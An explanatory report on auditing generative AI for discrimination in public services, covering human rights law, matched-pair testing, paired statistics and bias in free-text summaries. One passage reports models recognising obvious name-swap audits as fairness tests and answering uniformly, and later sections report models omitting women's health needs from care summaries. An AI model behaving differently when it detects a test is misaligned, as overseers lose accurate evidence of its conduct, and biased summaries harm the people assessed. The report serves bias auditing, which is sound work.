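# Testing generative AI for discrimination before and after deployment

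## What is unwanted bias in generative AI output, and when does it affect human rights?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to an instruction. Companies build it by training a statistical model on very large collections of existing material. Its output is probabilistic, so the same instruction can produce different text each time (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies*, 2023). Public bodies use it to summarise case files, sort applications, answer questions from the public and advise officials on decisions about people. Its output shows unwanted bias if it is systematically worse for some groups than for others and nothing in the task explains the difference. When that output feeds into a decision about a job, a benefit or a school place, the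 bias can become discrimination, which human rights treaties prohibit.

### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

A model is the trained network that produces the output. A system is the model together with everything around it in a particular task: the written instructions for each case, the documents supplied, the filters, the other software and the staff who read the result. A system can treat applicants unequally because of its instructions or documents, even if its model does well on a laboratory test of stereotypes. The March 2026 version of the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* similarly distinguishes intrinsic bias, which lies in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic bias, which appears when a model performs differently across groups in real use.

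The provider is the organisation, usually a private company, that trains the model, serves it to customers and eventually retires it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on real cases, and deployment is when that use begins. The Canadian commissioners make nearly the same distinction and add that one organisation can be both. They count an organisation that further trains a purchased model on its own data as a user of the technology, even though it now influences how the model behaves.

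A hypothetical benefits office makes one-off hardship payments. Its AI assistant, built on an outside company's language model, reads each application and the attached documents, writes a short summary and recommends payment or refusal. A caseworker then makes and signs the final decision.

### Unwanted bias and the harm it does

Generative AI output shows unwanted bias when it differs systematically between groups of people in ways the task does not justify. The difference must be systematic because output also varies by chance from run to run. Two applicants in the same position may get different recommendations for that reason alone, so a single odd result is weak evidence of bias.

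The reference to the task is needed because many differences in output are proper. The benefits office should distinguish a household with no income from one with savings, and an applicant's disability-related costs should change the result. An assistant that ignored those costs would produce more uniform output but serve disabled people badly. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, likewise said in *General comment No. 18* (1989) that enjoying rights on an equal footing does not always mean identical treatment.

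The harm comes in two forms, which *AI Insights* calls representational and allocational. Output causes representational harm by how it portrays a group or by leaving the group out. If the office asks its assistant for a leaflet about local health services, and every doctor in the draft is a man and every nurse a woman, the office is about to publish a stereotype, even though nobody has lost a payment. Allocational harm affects who receives a job, a benefit or a service. If the assistant recommends refusing otherwise identical applications more often when the applicant's name is common among a minority, people in that minority lose money.

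The line between representational and allocative harm is not always clear. *AI Insights* classifies speech recognition's higher error rates for black speakers as representational harm. But if a benefits telephone line used the same software, callers whose words it got wrong could lose their claims.

Allocational harm is more clearly linked to human rights because it affects something a person can claim. The way output portrays people can also engage a state's obligations. Article 4 of the UN General Assembly's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) requires states not to permit public authorities to promote or incite racial discrimination. It is hard to argue that text a public body publishes under its own name falls outside that rule merely because software drafted it.

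### Where the bias comes from

Much unwanted bias starts in the training text. A language model learns which words tend to follow others, and so absorbs the uneven ways people have described one another for centuries. *AI Insights* lists several imbalances in this text: some groups appear more often than others, certain regions dominate, internet sources include hateful material, and academic sources lack the variety of everyday language. The guidance concludes that bias in language models is "fundamentally unavoidable", which is a fair description of the associations inside a model. But not every system built on the model will produce unequal results in every task, so deployers have to test their own systems to find out.

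After initial training, providers tune the model on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers. *AI Insights* presents tuning mainly as a remedy for bias, because a provider can penalise stereotyped answers and reward balanced ones. But tuning can also introduce the raters' own assumptions into the model.

The deployer's instructions are another source of unwanted bias, and are easy to overlook because they read like ordinary office policy. Suppose the benefits office tells its assistant to mark an application as weak if the applicant cannot show twelve months of rent receipts from one address. The instruction mentions no group, but refugees and women who have recently fled a violent partner will often be unable to meet this requirement. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a similar problem in real European welfare systems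 that predict fraud, where the category of "risk" and the predictors chosen for it reflect entrenched stereotypes about people living in poverty. Those systems are mostly older predictive tools, but an official can introduce the same category into a generative system by typing a request for "risky" claims.

Bias also enters through the documents supplied for each case. Xenidis notes that systems reproduce prejudice from the historical data they process as well as from their training data. If earlier caseworkers were quicker to describe some families than others as "uncooperative", a faithful summary of the file will repeat the word.

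Deleting names and ethnic origin from the file does not prevent discrimination, because a postcode, a former school or a way of writing can stand in for the missing trait. *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to its member states, calls this discrimination by proxy, where a difference in treatment is based on seemingly neutral information that correlates with a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are traits such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

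The cause of an unequal result is rarely clear from the result alone, and who can act on it depends on the cause. For example, a benefits office can rewrite its instructions to a model in an afternoon, but it cannot change the data the provider trained the model on.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Unwanted bias is a description of output. Discrimination is a legal category, and it comes in a direct and an indirect form.

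Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), its registry's summary of the case law, describes it as a difference in treatment, based on an identifiable characteristic, between people in "analogous, or relevantly similar situations". In *Ēcis v. Latvia* (2019), the Court found a violation in a blanket ban on prison leave for men in closed prisons. The benefits office would face the same kind of complaint if its assistant recommended refusing an applicant because her name suggests a particular ethnic origin.

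Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule or practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The rent-receipt instruction may be an example, even if nobody at the office intended the result. The Human Rights Committee and the convention on racial discrimination both define discrimination by its "purpose or effect".

It can be hard to tell which form of discrimination is present in a generative system's output. No written rule connects the applicant's name to the recommendation, and the reasons the assistant gives may not be what produced its answer. According to Xenidis, equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment, can usefully advise on questions such as whether to classify an algorithmic harm as direct, indirect or intersectional (arising from a combination of characteristics).

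A distinction is discriminatory only if it lacks justification. Under the European Convention, the justification must be objective and reasonable, so the Court checks whether the difference in treatment has a legitimate aim and whether the means are proportionate to that aim. The Human Rights Committee requires reasonable and objective criteria and a purpose that is legitimate under the Covenant. Many national statutes are stricter and allow a general defence of justification only for indirect discrimination.

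Preventing false claims is a legitimate aim for the benefits office. Whether the receipt rule is proportionate depends on facts such as whether a landlord's letter would prevent them just as well, and how many people in real hardship the rule turns away.

Some disadvantages are also too slight to count as unlawful discrimination. In *Ádám and Others v. Romania* (2020), pupils from the Hungarian minority complained that they had to sit two more examinations than ethnic Romanians over the same number of days. The Court accepted that this was inconvenient but found no violation, because the burden did not reach the threshold of the Convention's general equality clause. Finding a statistical gap in an assistant's recommendations therefore does not establish that the gap is unlawful.

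### What the treaties ask of a state that uses AI

The main human rights treaties were written decades before generative AI, but they bind the state in everything its officials do, whatever tools they use.

In 1966, the UN General Assembly adopted the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in the same resolution. Article 2 of the civil and political covenant obliges states to secure the rights it lists without distinction of any kind. Article 26 goes further and guarantees everyone equality before the law and effective protection against discrimination. The Human Rights Committee reads Article 26 as a separate right that prohibits discrimination "in law or in fact" in every field that public authorities regulate. Article 26 therefore covers a hardship payment, even though the civil and political covenant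 contains no right to a benefit. Article 9 of the economic and social covenant does contain a right to social security, and Article 2 of that covenant requires states to guarantee it without discrimination.

The words "in fact" mean that governments have to examine what happens in practice as well as what their laws say. In 1989 the Committee complained that governments' reports usually cited their constitutions and equal opportunity laws but very often left out the information that would reveal discrimination in practice. A public body makes the same omission if it answers questions about its AI system by citing only its equality policy.

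In Europe, the central provision is Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, but the facts of a case need only fall within the wider ambit of one of those rights. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 14 to various welfare benefits through the right to property. Protocol No. 12, which is optional, removes the restriction to Convention rights. It covers any right set out in law and forbids discrimination by any public authority, including in discretionary decisions such as the award of certain subsidies. Twenty states had ratified it by August 2025, so the extent of protection in Europe depends partly on the country.

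The convention on racial discrimination is the most specific about public bodies. States must ensure that all public authorities, national and local, refrain from racial discrimination. They must also review their policies, and amend or annul laws and regulations that have the effect of creating or perpetuating it. The areas the convention protects include social security and social services. It does not apply to distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens, which matters in benefits work. This exception can apply to an assistant that enforces a lawful nationality condition, but not to one that recommends refusal for citizens with foreign-sounding names.

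The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination both require states to provide effective remedies for people whose rights the authorities violate. States also have duties to prevent discrimination by private parties, which is relevant to the companies that supply generative AI models.

The Council of Europe has turned these general duties into recommendations on AI, which carry political weight but are not legally binding. Under these recommendations, governments should first decide whether AI is appropriate for a given use. They should then have the risks of discrimination assessed before deployment and during use, and ensure that affected people learn what part a system played in a decision. Where a system significantly affects rights, governments should also provide human oversight and a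 way to appeal.

The Committee of Ministers also notes that using a system can result in discrimination even if the system complies with every AI-specific law. Xenidis similarly argues that the technical safeguards for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act of 2024 support compliance with equality law but cannot ensure it. A supplier's certificate of conformity with AI rules therefore does not change the benefits office's equality obligations.

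### How an output affects rights when an official signs the decision

In the benefits office, a caseworker makes every decision. Xenidis reports that such combinations of machine and human input are very widely used. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so real human involvement can take a case outside it. Equality law also covers decisions that are only partly automated. The Canadian commissioners warn of discriminatory outcomes in administrative decisions whether or not the process is fully automated, and they hold the organisation accountable for the decision.

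A summary can harm an applicant by leaving something out. Suppose an applicant writes four pages and mentions on the third that she pays for taxis to dialysis three times a week. The assistant's summary covers her rent, debts and income but omits the taxis. The caseworker reads the summary, applies the rules correctly and refuses the application. If the assistant makes such omissions more often for disabled applicants, or for people writing in a second language, the office is disadvantaging a group even though every caseworker has acted in good faith. Nobody can detect this pattern from a single file, because each summary reads well on its own.

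A draft recommendation influences the decision more openly. If the draft is a refusal with reasons, a caseworker who agrees only has to sign it, but has to argue against it to approve payment. *AI Insights* warns that people may trust automated recommendations without scrutiny because they appear objective. The effect probably varies a good deal between offices, depending on the caseload and how easily staff can open the original application.

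An older case from Austria, involving a predictive tool, shows that a system can be harmful even when it only advises people. The national employment agency developed a prototype that estimated jobseekers' prospects, to help caseworkers decide how to allocate support. Xenidis cites research from 2020 that found the prototype discriminated against single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others.

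Checking outputs more carefully helps only up to a point. The New Zealand Government's *Bias, discrimination, fairness, equity and GenAI*, guidance for public servants, includes a scenario in which an official uses generative AI to gather information for deciding whom to prioritise for support. It advises consulting an expert or members of the community concerned, and comparing the information with authoritative sources. These checks should catch false statements but are less likely to catch a difference between groups, since an account of one applicant can be accurate yet less detailed and sympathetic than the account of another.

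Chatbots can affect people's rights before any official is involved. A woman who asks the benefits office's chatbot whether she qualifies, and is wrongly told no, may never apply. The office then has no application to review, and she has no refusal to appeal against, so her right to an effective remedy is of little use unless she finds out that the answer was wrong. Xenidis thinks that the discriminatory features of chatbots probably do less harm than those of fraud detection, which seems right for questions about opening hours but is harder to accept for questions about entitlement.

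## How do matched-pair tests find discrimination before deployment?

A matched-pair test gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Real case files rarely allow this comparison, because two applicants from different groups usually also differ in income, debts or the way they write. A public body that writes its own test cases can hold those things constant and run the test before the system handles any real applications.

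### From job applications to language models

Matched-pair tests come from research on human employers. Early studies in the United States sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are truly alike, and actors who know the purpose of a study can change their behaviour. Written applications avoid both problems. In the best-known experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They usually sent four résumés per advertisement, randomly giving two of them white-sounding names and the other two black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed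 to them.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared callbacks for each job advertisement. Most employers treated the two groups equally, usually because they called no one back. But 111 favoured the white-sounding names and 46 favoured the black-sounding ones. If names made no difference, those two numbers should be about the same.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to AI. They first had a model rate real, unaltered applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Some groups did better than others, but which racial group did best depended on the passing score, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications. So they made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had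 eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old, but the direction of the result is still instructive. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the gaps may come from providers' tuning against bias. A test should therefore look for gaps in both directions.

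### Choosing the task and the cases

The benefits office would test its whole assistant, with the instructions and document formats that caseworkers will use. The simplest outcome to record is whether the assistant recommends payment or refusal, since free-text summaries need a different kind of scoring. The office would also decide in advance which protected characteristics to test and in which combinations.

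In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and had them assign each call one of five priority levels. They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts in English and Mandarin. In the pairs on religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the pairs on race, one version described the suspect as a black man and the other gave no description. The pairs on gender swapped a man for a woman. Each model classified every version 30 times in each language, which produced 19,800 outputs.

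Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The average gap between versions of these calls, ignoring direction, was 0.015 of a priority level. The other nine pairs described situations that called for judgement, such as a bag left in a subway station or a man standing near a monument, and their average gap was 0.207. Every gap of half a level or more came from these ambiguous calls. A benefits office that tested only obvious approvals and refusals would probably find no discrimination, whichever assistant it had bought, so many of its test cases should be ones on which experienced caseworkers disagree.

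The office should also look at each type of case separately. In English, a sign that someone was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned-bag call by an average of 0.385 of a level but lowered the priority of the call about the man near the monument by 0.233. An overall average would hide much of both effects.

The gaps also differed by language. Gender gaps averaged 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while race gaps averaged 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. Nine of the 15 pairs showed bias in the same direction in both languages, three showed it in opposite directions, and three showed no gap in either. The size of the bias changed much more often than its direction, so Guey and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that bias changes direction between languages. An office that accepts applications in several languages should still run its pairs in all of them.

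The study has only five pairs for each characteristic. The race pairs also compare a described suspect with an undescribed one, so they cannot show whether the models would have responded the same way to "a white man".

Most test cases are invented, and results from invented text might not carry over to real text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, checked this in an audit of 1.9 billion data points from 16 models in three languages. They had a model write sentences with a gap for a name, then filled the gap with different politicians, countries or companies. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the correct label, so the name should not have mattered. They then repeated the test with real texts, including news articles, tweets and fact-checked statements. Bias scores from the invented and real texts had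 correlations between 0.74 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

This supports the use of synthetic cases, but a benefits office should not rely on it too heavily. The audit covered politicians, countries and companies, not applicants from protected groups, and it used single sentences and short texts, while the office has long files. Elbouanani and colleagues also had a model rewrite natural sentences that contained confounding details, which may have made those sentences more like the synthetic ones. A high correlation means that the same names do well or badly in both kinds of text, but the gaps between names could still differ considerably in size. The office can check this itself by adding some closed files to the test, with the personal details replaced.

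### Changing one signal

The office copies each case and changes one sign of group membership in the copy, usually the name, with pronouns and titles to match. It must also remove or replace details that contradict the new identity. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, removed mentions of husbands and wives and replaced the applicants' colleges.

The person or model making the decision has to recognise the group being signalled. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago to classify each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that were distinctively black in the birth records but that many people did not recognise as such. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization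 and Bias* (2026) reports much weaker recognition. When a prompt contained a name meant to suggest a black user, Llama 3.1 inferred a black user in 4.7% to 11.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8.6% to 35.6%. Gaebler and colleagues had picked the most distinctive names from a voter register, which may explain part of the difference. If a model does not recognise the signal, finding no gap is weak evidence that it treats the groups equally.

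The two applications in a pair should differ in substance only in the trait being tested. Swapping a name is fairly safe, but rewriting an application in another style can alter the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), an audit of decisions on consumer complaints, used two models to check rewritten complaints for factual changes. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%. Because automated checkers can disagree this much, a person should read a sample of the pairs.

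Names can suggest gender and ethnic origin, and sometimes religion or age, but not disability. To test for disability discrimination, the office has to write the disability into the file, which may add differences that should affect the result, such as the cost of taxis to dialysis. The office could instead use a detail that has no bearing on entitlement, such as whether the applicant volunteers for a deaf people's association or a gardening club. Where the disability does affect entitlement, equal treatment is the wrong standard. The office then needs cases with known correct answers, and should compare how often the assistant gets them right for disabled and non-disabled applicants.

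Even for ethnic origin, a name is a narrow signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their results do not represent the average African American, who may not have such a distinctive name. Names can also suggest social class, although in their data the names of children with less educated mothers did not draw fewer callbacks. Models also react to more than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research in which a résumé's prose revealed the applicant's identity even after identifying details were removed.

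A more serious limitation is that matched pairs miss most indirect discrimination. Both versions of a file contain the same rent receipts, for example, so the test shows no gap however many refugees the rent-receipt instruction turns away. Similarly, Gaebler and colleagues note that software that deletes names before rating applicants would pass a name-swap test. Yet when they removed names and pronouns from the real applications in their study, the differences between groups changed little, and models could still infer race and gender from what remained. To find this kind of harm, the office has to compare outcomes across a realistic mix of applicants. It could use the impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the most favoured group.

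### Running the pairs

Testers should give the assistant each version in a separate session. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models sets of four applications that were identical except for the names and told them to rank the candidates, with ties allowed. The models ranked the candidates as tied every time. When the researchers later asked the models the purpose of such a request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers. A test this obvious doesn't show how a model behaves when applications arrive one at a time.

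Because output is partly random, the office should run each version several times. Providers offer a temperature setting that controls the randomness, but Vohra and Ravikiran note that setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Running some unchanged files twice also helps. If identical files get different recommendations 8% of the time, the office knows that many of its split results are noise.

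Repeated runs make the result for each case more precise but do not add cases. Guey and colleagues ran each transcript 30 times at temperature zero, with ten different sets of opening and closing phrases. These runs are closer to ten observations of one scenario than to 30, and they provide no evidence about other kinds of emergency call.

The text around the application can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates were identical apart from a label for gender or race. Twenty of the job advertisements used "agentic" words such as *competitive* and *decisive*, and twenty used "communal" words such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. Women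 averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones, a statistically significant difference. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, which was not significant. When the researchers hid the job titles, the difference for women was still 0.69, so most of it came from the job descriptions.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women. For discrimination, though, it is more relevant to compare women and men with the same advertisement. Women scored 0.13 points below men with agentic wording and 0.42 points above them with communal wording. The researchers also tested the change for each gender separately, which does not establish that the two changes differ.

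The race results also need care, because the wide gap appeared under the equal-opportunity wording and favoured black candidates. With that wording, the average was 8.45 for black candidates and 7.16 for white candidates. When the wording changed to phrases about cultural fit and tradition, the averages fell to 6.25 and 6.16. The fall was much larger for black candidates, but it left them roughly level with white candidates.

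The models also received only the label for each candidate, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this probably made the effects larger than they would be with a full application. The study still gives the benefits office good reason to run its pairs with the exact instructions it plans to use, and with a few reasonable rewordings. Gaebler and colleagues tested rewordings and got similar results.

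### Comparing the two versions

Suppose the office runs 1,000 pairs. Version A of each application has a name common in the majority population, and version B has a name common in a minority. These are invented results:

| | B: payment | B: refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: payment | 550 | 70 | 620 |
| A: refusal | 40 | 340 | 380 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The assistant recommended payment for 620 of the A versions (62%) and 590 of the B versions (59%), a gap of 3 percentage points. Both versions got the same answer in 890 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 110. Only the A version got a recommendation for payment in 70 of those, and only the B version did in 40. The difference is 30 pairs out of 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

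Another 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different gap, so the office needs a range. For paired results, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one test to the next, is

√(70 + 40 − (70 − 40)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0104,

or about 1.04 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2 points on either side, and so a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. If the office repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated in this way would contain the true gap.

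McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain the imbalance. If the name had no effect, a split pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin, and the office would expect about 55 of each. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(70 − 40)² ÷ (70 + 40) = 900 ÷ 110 ≈ 8.18.

If the name had no effect, a value at least this high would occur with a probability of about 0.004. This is the p-value, not the probability that the assistant is fair. The same calculation with Bertrand and Mullainathan's 111 and 46 employers gives a value of about 26.9, which is far stronger evidence of an effect.

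Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes differences between applications that would otherwise obscure the effect of the name. If the office had ignored the pairs and treated its results as 2,000 separate applications, the interval would have run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points and the p-value would have been about 0.17.

If the test cases resemble real ones, a gap of 3 points means about 300 fewer recommendations for payment among every 10,000 applicants with names like those in version B. The interval gives a range of about 100 to 500.

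### How many names, and how many comparisons

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent, which they are not if the office reused the same few names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés from "Aisha" drew callbacks 2.2% of the time and those from "Ebony" 9.6%, almost the same as the average for white-sounding names. An experiment using only Aisha would have exaggerated the discrimination, and one using only Ebony might have missed it. Some of the spread is chance, since each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés, but the differences among the black women's names were larger than chance would easily explain.

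A standard correction shows how much reusing names increases the uncertainty. If each pair of names appears in *m* test pairs, and results that share the same names have a correlation of *r*, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Suppose *r* is only 0.02. With ten pairs of names used 100 times each, the factor is 2.98, and the interval widens to between −0.5 and 6.5 points, which includes zero. With 100 pairs of names used ten times each, which takes the same number of model calls, the factor is 1.18 and the interval is about 0.8 to 5.2 points. Reusing a small number of case files causes the same problem, which is why Gaebler and colleagues grouped their results by original application when they calculated their margins of error.

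Published audits vary a lot in how many names they use. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty full names for each combination of race and gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, has five, and drops each name in turn to check whether the results depend on it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a repeated audit of venture-funding decisions, used three for each gender in each origin group and lists this among its limitations.

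The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of comparisons. An office that tests five characteristics on four types of application makes 20 comparisons. Even if the assistant is perfectly fair, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The office's result of 0.004 is significant with eight comparisons, where the threshold is about 0.006, but not with 20, where it is 0.0025. The office therefore has to write down its list of comparisons before it sees any results.

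The Bonferroni correction is strict and can hide real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a looser threshold at each step, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged findings. With 20 comparisons, the second-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.005.

### When the test finds no gap

Recent models can pass matched-pair tests. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering job applications, loans and medical triage, and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In the hiring task, black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092). This very small difference is in the same direction as the one Gaebler and colleagues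 found with older models.

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's result depends more on its design than on demographic bias. Part of their evidence is that candidates gained 0.11 places in a ranking from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race. A change in the wording of the instructions also seemed to reverse the results for black candidates, until the researchers noticed that they had given the two groups different applications in that part of the test. When they compared matching applications, the effect fell from −0.32 points to −0.01. Their conclusion holds for names on these applications, but it does not refute the gaps that Guey and colleagues found with explicit descriptions of people in ambiguous emergency calls.

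A test that finds "no significant gap" may have used too few pairs to detect one. In the benefits office's example, where 11% of pairs split, about 1,000 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. Detecting a 1-point gap with the same probability would take about 8,600 pairs, and a test with 200 pairs would miss most gaps that matter. The office should decide before testing what size of gap would be unacceptable, and treat the result as reassuring only if the whole confidence interval is below that size.

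The benefits office can also check whether the test detects a known bias by switching a set number of version B recommendations from payment to refusal before it runs the analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly added artificial disparities of known size to their triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

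## How can bias be measured in free text such as summaries and advice?

A tester can count how often an assistant recommends payment or refusal, but a summary has no single outcome to count. Two summaries of the same application can differ in dozens of words without affecting the decision, or in one phrase that leads to a refusal. The harm may come from a missing fact, such as the applicant's taxis to dialysis, or from softer wording. "Has some difficulty with shopping" and "cannot leave the flat alone" might both be fair descriptions of the same person, but the second makes a much stronger case for help.

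Testers can still build matched pairs and have the system summarise both versions. They then need a way to score the summaries.

### A test on real care records

The London School of Economics produced the first study to measure gender bias in AI summaries of real care records, according to its press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). The study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), used descriptions of 617 older people's needs that social workers in one London local authority had written between 2010 and 2020. Meta's Llama 3 produced a version of each record with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Software then checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words.

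Four models summarised both versions. Meta's BART and Google's T5 date from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024. Each model used six length limits, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The press release mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

Rickman listed words related to several themes and counted them in the summaries. The original records used these words equally often for each gender, so any gap came from the summarising model. These are the counts for the two newer models:

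| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three gaps for Gemma were statistically significant. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure in the study. The 2019 models fell in between. BART, for example, added a sentence about "unwise decisions" to one woman's summary but not to the man's.

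Counts of individual words showed more clearly how Gemma's summaries differed for men and women. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men, because it often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's described a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman's read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

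A gap like this could arise because the model leaves out a woman's illness or invents one for a man. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term missing from the record. Most of the difference therefore came from omissions in the women's summaries.

Councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who reads Gemma's summaries might give a man more care than a woman in the same condition, or give it sooner. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to reduce the effect but not remove it. The study did not test this, since no social worker made decisions from the summaries. Gemma's gap in physical health words was less than 5%, so the risk lies more in particular summaries than in the average. LSE reports that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear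 which models they use.

### What word counts and sentiment scores can miss

Word counts are quick to produce and easy to check, but they ignore context. Gemma used "needs" more often for women (3,656 times, against 3,209 for men) because it wrote vaguely that a woman had "care needs" where it described a man as disabled or unable to do something. The count alone could be mistaken for greater attention to women's needs. Differences in rare words are also hard to test. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for statistical significance, but Rickman points out that a single such remark could influence a care professional.

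Sentiment scorers are trained models that rate how positive or negative a text is. Two of them rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. That would count against the men in a job reference, but it probably helps them in a care file, because a bleaker description suggests greater need. Testers therefore can't tell which group a sentiment gap harms without knowing what the reader will use the text for.

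The scorers can also be unreliable. The two that Rickman used had a correlation of only 0.09 and gave different results for which gender BART described more positively. Rickman had also tried a third scorer on the original records but rejected it because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender.

Average sentiment can be nearly the same across groups even when the wording differs. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, gave four models 1,073 synthetic résumés under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender, and collected nearly a million summaries. The largest gap in average sentiment between groups was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were also largely stable, but the sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job changed with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. These changes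 made a second model's simulated hiring decisions less stable.

The changes in wording did not consistently favour any group, so comparing group averages would have missed them. Nghiem and colleagues detected them by comparing summaries written under different names with repeated summaries under the same name. The benefits office could use its repeated runs of unchanged files in the same way.

### Checking for omitted facts

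For the benefits office, the most useful score is probably the omission rate, which is the share of important facts that a summary leaves out. Before they see any output, caseworkers can list the facts in each test file that bear on the decision, such as rent, debts and the cost of treatment. If a file has ten such facts and the summary contains eight, the omission rate is 20%. The office can compare this rate between the two versions of each file, using the statistics for matched pairs.

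Omissions are common enough to be worth counting. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, more than twice the 1.47% rate for invented content. These overall rates do not show whether more was omitted from some patients' notes than from others'.

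*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) scored summaries of medical studies on whether they preserved the patients' age group. A treatment that is safe for adults can harm children, so losing this detail is dangerous. The three models tested preserved age information least well in summaries of studies on adults, and invented details more often for under-represented groups.

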